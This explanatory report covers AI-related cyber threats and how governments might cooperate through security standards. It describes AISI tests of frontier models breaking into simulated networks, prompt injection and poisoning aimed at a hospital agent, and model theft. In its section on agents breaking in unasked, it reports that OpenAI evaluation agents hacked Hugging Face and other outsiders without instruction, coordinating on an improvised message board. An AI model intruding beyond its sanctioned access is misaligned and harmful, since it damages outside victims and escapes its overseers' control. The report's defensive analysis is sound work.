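# International cybersecurity standards and defence alliances against AI threats

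## What are the AI threats, and what can countries do about them together?

Governments cooperate on cybersecurity by writing common security standards, sharing warnings, helping each other recover from attacks and negotiating limits on what they do to each other's networks. Technical bodies, police forces and military alliances have done parts of this for decades, but attackers' tools have changed. Since spring 2026, frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) have been able to find weaknesses in software and use them to break into whole networks, with little human help and at low cost. Rival countries run much of the same software, so American and Chinese hospitals often have the same weaknesses.

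People use "AI threat" for three different things: people attacking with AI, people attacking AI systems, and AI agents breaking into systems that nobody told them to access. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task on its own. The underlying mechanics predate all three, and two attacks from 2017 illustrate them.

### How one flaw crossed the world

The code that Microsoft's Windows operating system uses to share files over a network once contained a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake that an attacker can use. The US National Security Agency found it and wrote an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break into a computer. The flaw was then a zero-day, meaning that Microsoft didn't know about it and no fix existed, so even careful users had no protection. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a patch, an update that corrects the mistake. In April an anonymous group called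 the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit. In May somebody built that exploit into WannaCry, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, scrambled the files it reached and displayed a demand for money.

By then the flaw was no longer a zero-day, because a patch had been available for two months. The patch protected computers from the exploit, but a great many did not have it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the attack hit over 200,000 computer systems worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England before a researcher found a kill switch. The British and American governments later blamed North Korea.

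NotPetya followed within weeks. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses used. It spread out of Ukraine through the internal networks of multinational companies, and firms with no part in the conflict lost their systems. Chatham House attributes the attack to a Russia-backed criminal group, while the British and American governments blamed the Russian military.

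No government could have dealt with either attack alone. The British government could not repair Windows, arrest the people who wrote WannaCry or clean infected machines abroad that were still spreading it. Both attacks also took skilled people to write, and AI reduces the need for that skill.

### People attacking with AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, measures what an attacker could do with one. Its staff build cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model can attempt a break-in without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first scouting the network to controlling it fully, which AISI estimates at 20 hours of human work. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. Its developer, Anthropic,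 had released it only to selected organisations. The simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Within weeks, a newer version of the same model did better. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control equipment that the earlier version had failed to finish. The same update, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, tracks the length of task, in human expert time, that the best models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI researchers estimated that this length was doubling every eight months; by February 2026, their estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, succeeding so often on the longest tasks that the test could barely measure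 their limits. There is little doubt that capability is rising, but the exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks run to eight hours or more and few humans have been timed on those.

The hardest test, in December, used Zero Energy, a network that AISI spent five months building with strong controls and no deliberate way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped design it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber defence, reviewed it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. The December counts in the table below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

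| Results published | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
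| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra started with a network connection and no password, and had to recover the scrambled password of the research division's chief administrator account without being told how. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments on them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

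Several conditions made this easier than a real break-in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally block requests for help with hacking. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI defender was watching or responding. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, the patches dated from before September, and a mistake in the router's set-up let the models reach inner systems sooner than the designers intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. But AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could each improve the results.

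Today's attacks are much cruder. On 24 November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers take software that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences, and connect it to cheap open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) or to access bought from illegal resellers. The best known of these tools is Artex, which attackers reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The tools work faster than people do, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can spot them fairly easily for now. The NCSC found that the weaknesses they exploit are not new, and judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks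 it had seen.

In the US, the FBI similarly says that AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water and hospitals, whose failure endangers the public) began no later than October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

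The NCSC's reassurance and the Zero Energy result concern different attackers, so they are compatible even though the designers of Zero Energy had followed much of the good practice that the NCSC recommends. The NCSC was describing criminals with cheap models, while AISI was testing the strongest models with their safeguards removed, which ordinary OpenAI customers cannot buy. AISI itself expects that access to today's controlled capabilities may spread, which would narrow this gap. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave the timeline for AI's effect on cyber attack and defence as "not years, it is months". *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports this warning alongside the flood of newly discovered flaws that software makers are now patching.

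### People attacking AI systems

An attacker who wants a frontier model without safeguards can also try to steal one. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies the weights can run the model anywhere and train the safeguards out of it, and the developer cannot recall it.

Theft is one of several ways to attack an AI system. An attacker who can add material to the training data can poison it, so that the finished model gives harmful output on a cue the attacker has chosen. Attackers can also plant instructions in material the system reads, which requires no access to training. For example, if a hospital lets an AI agent read referral letters and change records, a stranger could hide a command in a letter, and the agent might carry it out as though a doctor had typed it. The NCSC and its Five Eyes counterparts have warned about agents with too much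 access to outside systems, data and tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, they also point out that agents can act faster than people can review what they do.

One attack shows how an intruder might get close to a model. Attackers tampered with TanStack, a family of free components that programmers build into web applications, and used it to reach two employee devices at OpenAI. The company said the attackers had not breached customer data. It brought in an outside forensics firm and replaced the digital certificates that prove an OpenAI app is genuine, giving users a deadline to update, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. Reaching two devices falls far short of stealing a model, but the attackers got in through shared code that OpenAI did not write, so securing the company's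 own buildings and servers would not have stopped them.

Washington's best-known complaint about stolen AI is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation copies what a model produces without taking its weights. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that China called the accusation groundless.

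### AI agents that break in unasked

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an evaluation, its own models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers around the world publish and download AI models. None of OpenAI's staff had ordered the intrusion. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation. Lim and Kok put the number of agents at 700.

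OpenAI published a longer technical account in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it shows that the agents had also entered systems belonging to other outsiders, including a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs, and that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, weeks before the disclosure. Staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but misjudged it and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

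An intrusion like this poses a problem for governments that ordinary crime does not, because there was no criminal to arrest and no hostile state to deter. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from an American company, with no quick way to tell whether it was an accident or an attack.

### Four jobs for governments

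Governments can respond to these threats together by setting common requirements, sharing warnings, assisting each other and exercising restraint. These measures require different amounts of trust, and a country may well agree to one with a rival while refusing another. To see how they differ, suppose a hospital keeps its patient records on a server with a known flaw, and someone abroad has pointed a tool like Artex at that server.

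**Common requirements** protect systems before an attack. States agree on a technical standard, a published specification against which someone can check a product or an organisation, and on conformity assessment, the testing, audit or declaration that shows the standard is met. For the hospital, this might mean that the maker of the records system has to supply patches for as long as the product is in use, that the hospital has to install them within days, and that nobody can log in with a stolen password alone. The attacker's tool then finds no easy way in. States need to agree across borders because hospitals buy equipment from foreign makers, whom their own health ministry may have little power to inspect. Common requirements would achieve the most against the attacks that the NCSC has seen so far, but Zero Energy is the reason to doubt that they will be enough against stronger models.

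**Shared warnings** help when attackers have already hit another victim. On 5 December the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a notice whose title uses the US administration's new term for AI. It lists internet addresses that attackers have used and traces that Artex may leave, such as the word "artex" in file names, or new accounts that appear within seconds. The hospital's technicians could search their logs for these signs and cut off the intruder before the records are gone. These details soon go out of date. The FBI cautions that an address may later pass to a harmless user and that attackers can change the labels their tools display, so a warning delayed two weeks by diplomatic clearance may be of little use.

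Rivals can also warn each other. In September, the United States proposed a system to China for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides would not need to trust each other first, only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. Designated contacts could also establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. If the victim in the Hugging Face scenario were Chinese, a call between those contacts might matter more than any list of addresses.

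**Mutual assistance** begins once the attacker is inside the hospital's network. The national incident response team, which takes reports of attacks and helps victims recover, may be busy with forty other hospitals. A partner country could send specialists to find the intruder and rebuild the servers, or lend computing capacity so that doctors can see records again. Chatham House recommends cross-border rapid response teams for middle powers, which lack the strongest AI models of their own. In August, more than 100 technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked governments to strengthen their incident response partnerships and give hospitals access to capable defensive AI. *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing* (Coker, 2026) summarises their letter. Some of the signatories sell such AI, though that does not make the request wrong. Assistance requires more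 trust than the other jobs because the helpers need to see inside the hospital's network, including its remaining flaws.

**Restraint** would mean that the attack never happens. In its simplest form, states promise to leave hospitals alone and to act against criminals on their own soil who attack them. The 2017 attacks suggest that this promise is too narrow. NotPetya did damage far from Ukraine because it spread by itself, so a useful promise would have to cover methods as well as targets. WannaCry depended on an exploit that an intelligence agency had written and then lost. If the agency had told Microsoft earlier, hospitals would have had more time to patch. Since the Hugging Face incident, restraint also has to include governments making AI companies contain their own tests. Hospitals don't pay for any of this protection, but they can't check that it is in place, and staff will probably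 learn that another state has broken its promise when their computers stop working.

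## What do existing security standards for AI require?

Governments that want common requirements for AI security can build on many existing documents. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) points to a collection of more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects, and finds that companies are unsure which ones to follow. The main texts on security come from Britain and its partners, the European standards body ETSI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and a Chinese committee called TC260. Most of these texts deal with protecting AI systems from attackers. They do much less to protect ordinary systems, such as a hospital's records server, from attacks by AI.

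### How British advice became a European standard

In November 2023 the NCSC published its *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which it wrote with CISA. Nineteen international partners endorsed them, but China did not. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems, with advice for developers at each stage. They are voluntary and too general to audit a company against.

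The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, each divided into provisions that use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The Code is voluntary, so even the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. The government planned from the start to turn the Code into an international standard through ETSI, which has over 900 member organisations from more than 60 countries.

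In April 2025 ETSI published the text of the British Code as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports 72 trackable items under the 13 principles. In December, ten months after the Code came out, ETSI adopted a revised version as a full European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) shares much of its wording with the Code. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the European standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

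That deadline applied to standards bodies and put no duty on companies. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations, so the standard does not seem to support any particular European law yet. The UK government promised to update its Code to match ETSI's text, but in May 2026 the Code's web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still listed no changes. The delay probably matters little because the two texts are so similar.

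EN 304 223 gives duties mainly to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators run it in their own organisation, and data custodians control the data it uses. One organisation can be all three. The duties follow the system from the first plans to its disposal:

| Stage | Principles | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 | Train staff, assess threats, limit the system's permissions, make human oversight possible |
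| Development | 5–9 | Keep an inventory, secure the infrastructure and suppliers, document data and models, test before release |
| Deployment | 10 | Explain to users how the system handles their data, and support them after an incident |
| Maintenance | 11–12 | Supply security updates, keep logs, watch for changes in behaviour |
| End of life | 13 | Delete data and configuration details securely |

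### A hospital agent under attack

A companion document, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), names the threat behind each provision and gives examples, including a hospital chatbot that offers general health advice and books appointments. An agent that can act on patient records is a harder case. Suppose a hospital buys one from a software company to read records and incoming letters and order blood tests and scans. In ETSI's terms, the company is the developer, the hospital is the system operator, and the records department is a data custodian.

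ETSI requires the data that goes into an AI system to be checked and cleaned. Suppose an attacker sends a hospital a referral letter with a command in white text on a white background, so that no clerk will notice it. A filter that strips out invisible text would remove that command, but it would miss a visible one worded like the many normal requests in referral letters.

Limits on what the agent can do are therefore more important than the filter. The standard allows the agent only the permissions on other systems that its job requires. If it cannot email files, a command to send a patient's history to an outside address fails, even when the agent tries to obey. ETSI's guide explains that these limits are needed because nobody can fully predict what an AI system will do, and an attacker can coerce it. The guide suggests listing all the system's connections and asking a security specialist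 what harm those connections could cause.

A command to order forty unnecessary scans would still get through, since ordering scans is the agent's job. A doctor who confirmed each order would stop it, but the standard only recommends building in a way for people to oversee the system. It requires technical measures to make oversight work only where the organisation is relying on oversight to control a risk.

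An attacker could also break into the server from which the company distributes its model and swap the model for an altered copy that leaves certain test results out of its summaries. ETSI requires developers to release a cryptographic hash for each model component they pass on. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one of the model's billions of numbers changes the hash. If the hospital computes the hash of the file it received and compares it with the released one, it will detect the swap, unless the attacker has replaced the released hash too. The comparison can't detect earlier tampering in a component that the company built in, as with TanStack, because the released hash would match the tampered version.

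Poisoned training data is harder to deal with. An attacker might edit public medical web pages so that a model trained on them gives bad advice about one drug. ETSI expects that poisoned data, if discovered at all, will probably be discovered after training, so its standard requires developers to document where they got public data, how they got it and how the model uses it. The standard also recommends that they record each page's address and when they collected it. If someone later reports that a page was poisoned, the developer can find out whether its model learned from that page, although a hospital may have been using the model for a year by then.

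An attacker could also attack the company's model without touching the hospital. They can send it huge numbers of questions and use the answers for distillation, or to try to recover parts of the training data, which is serious if that data included patient records. Developers who let outsiders' programs use a model through an API must apply controls against this. ETSI gives the example of limiting how fast anyone can send questions. This makes the attacks harder, though an attacker with hundreds of accounts can spread the questions among them.

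The last requirement, logging, applies when the others fail. If an intruder with a doctor's stolen password uses the agent to open thousands of records overnight, the hospital should have evidence, because it must log what the system and its users do. But analysing the logs for signs of a breach is only recommended (a "should" rather than a "shall"). A hospital could therefore meet every mandatory monitoring requirement without anyone checking the logs, and learn of the break-in only when patients complained.

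### Checking who complies

Some of ETSI's requirements are easy to check, such as the requirement to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Others give auditors almost nothing to measure. For example, developers and operators must ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but the standard sets no test for this. Operators may also consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls, so two hospitals could run the same agent, one with a doctor confirming every order and one without, and both could claim to comply.

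This vagueness matters most for high-stakes threats such as the theft of a frontier model's weights. EN 304 223 addresses weights directly in a single sentence, which requires "proportionate protections" where weights could be confidential. Its provisions on access control and secure infrastructure also help, but the standard does not distinguish between a company guarding one of the world's most capable models and a shop that runs a chatbot.

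ETSI is adding documents that may fill some of these gaps. TS 104 216, which covers how to assess whether an AI system meets the standard, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. That month ETSI (2026) released TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuous assessment, reasoning that buyers learn little from a one-off audit of a system that keeps changing through updates and retraining. In June it published security requirements for the computing platforms on which developers train and run models, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026). These requirements are closer to what protecting weights would take. In January ETSI (2026) also announced a report on generative AI that will deal mostly with deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality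 and copyright.

### What ISO and NIST add

ISO and IEC took longer than ETSI. Their joint committee began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, and ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026. The standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. According to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a review on the specialist website ISO27001security, it covers at least a dozen attacks, including poisoning, model theft and hidden instructions. Each gets about a page on how the attack works, what damage it could do, and how to detect and reduce it. The hospital's technicians might learn more from this standard than from EN 304 223, because it explains the attacks in more detail. But ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so it doesn't give the hospital a list of requirements to hold a supplier to.

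A company can get a certificate for *ISO/IEC 42001*, an older standard on how to manage AI within an organisation. Its 38 controls cover matters such as data governance, bias and the use of outside suppliers. They do not cover technical security, for which organisations use ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security. A 42001 certificate therefore shows the hospital that its supplier runs its AI work in an orderly way, but not whether the agent would obey a command hidden in a letter.

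NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is the only Western text here that deals directly with attacks made using AI. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is voluntary guidance that groups security work into governing, identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering. The profile applies that work to three aims. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in an organisation's own defence, and "Thwart" covers resilience against attackers who use AI, which is relevant even to organisations that own no AI.

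The profile is unfinished. The December 2025 version is a preliminary draft, open for comments until January 2026. NIST has since renamed the profile to match the US administration's term for AI. It held three working sessions in April and May and had planned a fuller draft for this year, but in mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The preliminary draft predates Mythos Preview and the stronger models that followed it.

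Standards and guidance are also still being extended to cover AI agents. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compared the best-known catalogues of attacks on AI. It judged that the one from the research organisation MITRE did not cover systems of several agents and their tools, and that those from NIST and the software security group OWASP covered them only in part. Cisco sells AI security products, and the report gave its own framework full marks in all seven categories, so the scores deserve some suspicion. However, NIST seems to have seen a similar need to cover agents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft of its catalogue that focuses on attacks on agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until 18 December. The catalogue will give other standards a shared vocabulary, but it does not set any requirements.

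### How far the Chinese texts overlap

China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* are binding and apply to both open and closed models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the measures concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on issues specific to advanced AI, such as testing for unplanned behaviour.

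The work of TC260, the committee responsible for China's national cybersecurity standards, is closer to the Western texts. TC260 issued an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework is guidance, and most of its technical risks also appear in ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to mislead a model, theft of models and weak links among suppliers. It also lists the use of AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities, which the ETSI standard leaves out.

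TC260's security requirements for generative AI services, which came out in 2024 and became a recommended national standard in 2025, are much more specific than anything in EN 304 223. For example, a provider must have people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from its training data, and at least 96% must pass. An official could check that far more easily than "proportionate protections". But the inspectors look mainly for content that is illegal or politically unacceptable in China. The test would be a poor defence against poisoning, because a sample of 4,000 would almost certainly miss a few hundred malicious pages among hundreds of millions.

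ETSI and TC260 address many of the same attacks on AI systems, and both expect developers to keep records of where their training data came from. However, the Chinese requirements also restrict what a model can say. A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party would fail them, while EN 304 223 does not prohibit any opinions. A model that passed under one system might well fail under the other, even if the engineers on both sides agreed about every technical threat. Any common requirements would have to be limited to technical matters and leave rules on content to each country.

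| Text | Threats covered | Who it addresses | How testable | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 multinational Guidelines | Attacks on AI systems | Mainly developers | Low: general advice | None |
| UK government's Code | Attacks on AI systems | Developers, operators, data custodians | Mixed | Voluntary |
| ETSI's EN 304 223 | Attacks on AI systems | The same three groups | Mixed: some clear duties, many that depend on judgement | Voluntary European standard |
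| NIST's Cyber SI Profile | Attacks on AI systems and attacks using AI | Any organisation | Low so far: preliminary draft | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | At least a dozen attacks on AI systems | Organisations that develop or use AI | Low: guidance | Voluntary |
| *ISO/IEC 42001* | Poor management of AI | Organisations that develop or use AI | High for management, with certificates available | Voluntary |
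| TC260's governance framework | Attacks on AI systems, misuse and wider social risks | Developers, service providers and users | Low: guidance | None |
| TC260's requirements for generative AI services | Forbidden content, data and model security | Service providers | High in places, with numerical pass marks | Recommended standard that supports binding rules |

### Ordinary software attacked with AI

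The hospital could meet every provision of EN 304 223 and still lose its patient records, because an attacker with a tool like Artex could get in through an unpatched records server without touching the agent. Ordinary security measures, such as prompt patching and backups that an intruder cannot reach, would protect that server. The British government recognised this division between AI security and ordinary security when it published its AI Code as an addendum to a separate code for software in general. A country that adopted only the AI texts would lack the general security requirements that the AI Code was written to supplement.

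These gaps are mostly deliberate. ETSI puts the misuse of AI outside the scope of its guide, though it notes that several of the same controls could help, including monitoring and limits on how fast customers can send requests. These controls could plausibly work when a developer runs the model on its own servers, but not for open-weight models, because an attacker can run a copy without sending the developer any requests. According to ISO27001security, ISO/IEC 27090 likewise addresses the concerns of organisations that own AI systems and leaves out the harm that people do to others with AI.

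The Hugging Face incident shows another gap in the standards. EN 304 223 requires developers to use dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical barriers around them and no more access than the work needs. Had OpenAI applied that strictly to its evaluations, it might have contained the agents. But ETSI's stated reason for the requirement is to keep training data inside those environments. The standard focuses on protecting models from intruders, and none of its 13 principles covers protecting outsiders from a model that a company is testing.

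The standards contain arguments that these controls reduce breaches, but no measurements. The percentages published with the British Code show approval, with 80% of respondents to the government's consultation endorsing the plan and between 83% and 90% supporting each principle. ETSI doesn't estimate how many attacks its requirements would prevent, and warns that some of the added risk of using AI will remain whatever controls an organisation applies. The NCSC's judgement that good practice would have stopped nearly all the recent attacks is better support for acting now, but it concerns ordinary security and fairly crude attackers. A proper test of the AI standards would compare breaches at organisations that comply with breaches at similar ones that don't, but auditors will first have to agree on what counts as complying.

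## How does a standard take hold across rival countries?

A standard takes hold when a committee agrees on a text and laws, buyers or trading partners then put pressure on organisations to follow it. Rival countries agree on texts fairly often, since American, Chinese and Russian experts sit on many of the same committees. But they rarely accept each other's test results, so a certificate from a rival country's laboratory is usually of little use to a hospital.

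### From a proposal to an international standard

ISO and IEC are private organisations that work through national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution or the Standardization Administration of China. Each country has one vote, whatever its size. SBS's *How are standards drafted*, a guide for small businesses, explains that each national body gathers companies, consumers, public authorities and others in a "mirror committee" at home. That committee settles the position its delegates will take abroad. ISO divides the work into six stages:

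| Stage | What happens | What the text needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries on the committee vote for three months | A simple majority, and at least five countries that will supply experts |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | Agreement among the experts |
| Committee | Countries on the committee comment and vote | Consensus on the technical content |
| Enquiry | All ISO members vote within three months, after public comment | Two-thirds of the committee's participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
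| Approval | All members vote yes or no within two months | The same majorities |
| Publication | ISO publishes the standard | Nothing further |

These majorities make it hard for one country to block a text. If a committee has 30 participating members and 40 countries vote in all, at least 20 of the 30 must vote in favour and no more than 10 of the 40 against. The United States or China would need ten other countries to join it to stop the draft. But approval doesn't oblige any country to use the standard, because ISO's members can choose whether to adopt it nationally.

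An ISO/IEC standard usually takes 24 to 36 months, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). A text that is ready to go almost straight to the enquiry vote can take about nine months, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge. ISO also sets deadlines, and a committee that misses them risks losing the project.

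ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on attacks against AI systems, took about four years to produce. The German public could comment on the draft until July 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025). The final draft followed in March 2026, according to the Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026). The standard came out in October.

Companies join ETSI directly, without going through a national body. One of its technical committees can adopt a specification on its own, as one did with the first ETSI version of the British AI Code. A full European Standard also needs a public enquiry and a vote of national standards bodies, in which larger countries' votes carry more weight. ETSI's *Standards making process* describes a single procedure that combines the enquiry and the vote, which helps to explain how EN 304 223 was approved within months. It also helped that the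 British government had already written most of the text. According to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements* (2026), the national approval gives EN 304 223 a stronger status than the earlier specification.

American and Chinese companies can join ETSI and help write its drafts. But since a change to EU law in 2022, only national bodies from the EU and its single-market partners make the main decisions on standards that the European Commission has requested.

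The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies also take part. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers ISO and IEC more promising than the ITU for AI standards. It cites criticism that the ITU's looser procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and that some large American companies left as a result. The paper also criticises ISO and IEC for funding their work partly by selling standards. The German draft of ISO/IEC 27090 cost at least €74.40, while ETSI offers its documents free, according to its *Understanding standards*. A ministry can easily pay that, but a small supplier might struggle to pay for the dozens of standards it may need.

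### How a voluntary text gains force

The EU has the most developed way of giving a standard legal weight. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard in support of a particular law. Once the EU cites the finished "harmonised standard" in its Official Journal, a product that meets it gets a presumption of conformity, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains. This means regulators assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another method but has to show that it is good enough.

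The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, gives manufacturers a strong reason to use harmonised standards. Its main duties apply from December 2027. A company that sells password managers, for example, can assess its own product if it follows the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it must pay an outside body to examine the product. Chinese and American manufacturers that sell in the EU face the same choice, so a European standard can change products made in countries that had no vote on it.

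The AI Act relies on the same mechanism, but its standards are late. In May 2023 CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards bodies, accepted the Commission's request to write them. In November 2025 *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counted 15 published standards and 25 pieces of work under way. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. International standards don't fill this gap on their own, because a standard gives a presumption of conformity only if it is cited in the Official Journal, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out. A company could therefore follow ISO/IEC 27090 fully and gain no legal advantage in the EU.

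Public buyers can require a standard without waiting for a new law. A health ministry, for example, could write EN 304 223 into its next hospital contract. *Position* (2026) argues for a shared format for disclosing AI risks and predicts that large buyers such as the US Department of Defense and EU agencies will demand such disclosures within one or two years, and that the big cloud companies will settle on one format by about the third year. ISO and IEC might ratify that format within four or five years, but the paper does not assume they will. These are advocates' forecasts, and the precedent the paper cites was slower, since ISO/IEC 27001 took about a decade after 2005 to spread widely among companies. Public purchasing also has little influence between rivals that already exclude each other's suppliers from government contracts.

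Trade law applies to rivals more directly, because the United States, China and Russia all belong to the World Trade Organization. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to obstruct trade unnecessarily, unless a complaining member shows otherwise. However, the agreement allows exceptions for national security and does not cover government purchases. A government that suspects foreign software of spying can use either exemption, so the agreement probably does more to spread standards for baby monitors and office printers than for power stations.

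Insurers could also charge a hospital less if it followed a standard. This incentive looks weak for AI at present. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that traditional insurers are writing broad exclusions for AI into their policies because the risk from a system can change faster than an insurer can recalculate the price.

### What the Common Criteria countries accept from each other

Even when two countries require the same standard, a manufacturer may have to pay for testing in both. Mutual recognition removes the second test because each country accepts the other's certificates. The best precedent in cybersecurity is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), which is used to certify products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The manufacturer states which threats its product should withstand, a licensed laboratory checks that claim, and a national authority issues a certificate.

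The standard has seven assurance levels. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product has more security features. At level 1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the product behaves as described. By level 4 it also examines the design and some of the source code, and level 7 requires mathematical proofs about the design.

About thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Some, including the United States, Germany, France, Japan and India, issue certificates that the others accept. The rest only accept certificates, and Britain moved into this group in 2019. Members originally recognised each other's certificates up to level 4. Since 2014 the general limit has been level 2, but members still recognise certificates up to level 4 if the laboratory worked from a "collaborative protection profile", a list of requirements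 for one type of product that members have written together. They lowered the general limit partly because evaluations at the higher levels were hard to compare between countries. A smaller group of European states continued to recognise much higher levels among themselves for products such as smart cards.

China and Russia don't belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, but both have adopted the text of ISO/IEC 15408 as a national standard. Chinese and German engineers can therefore use the same vocabulary and similar checklists, but a German certificate doesn't replace a Chinese one.

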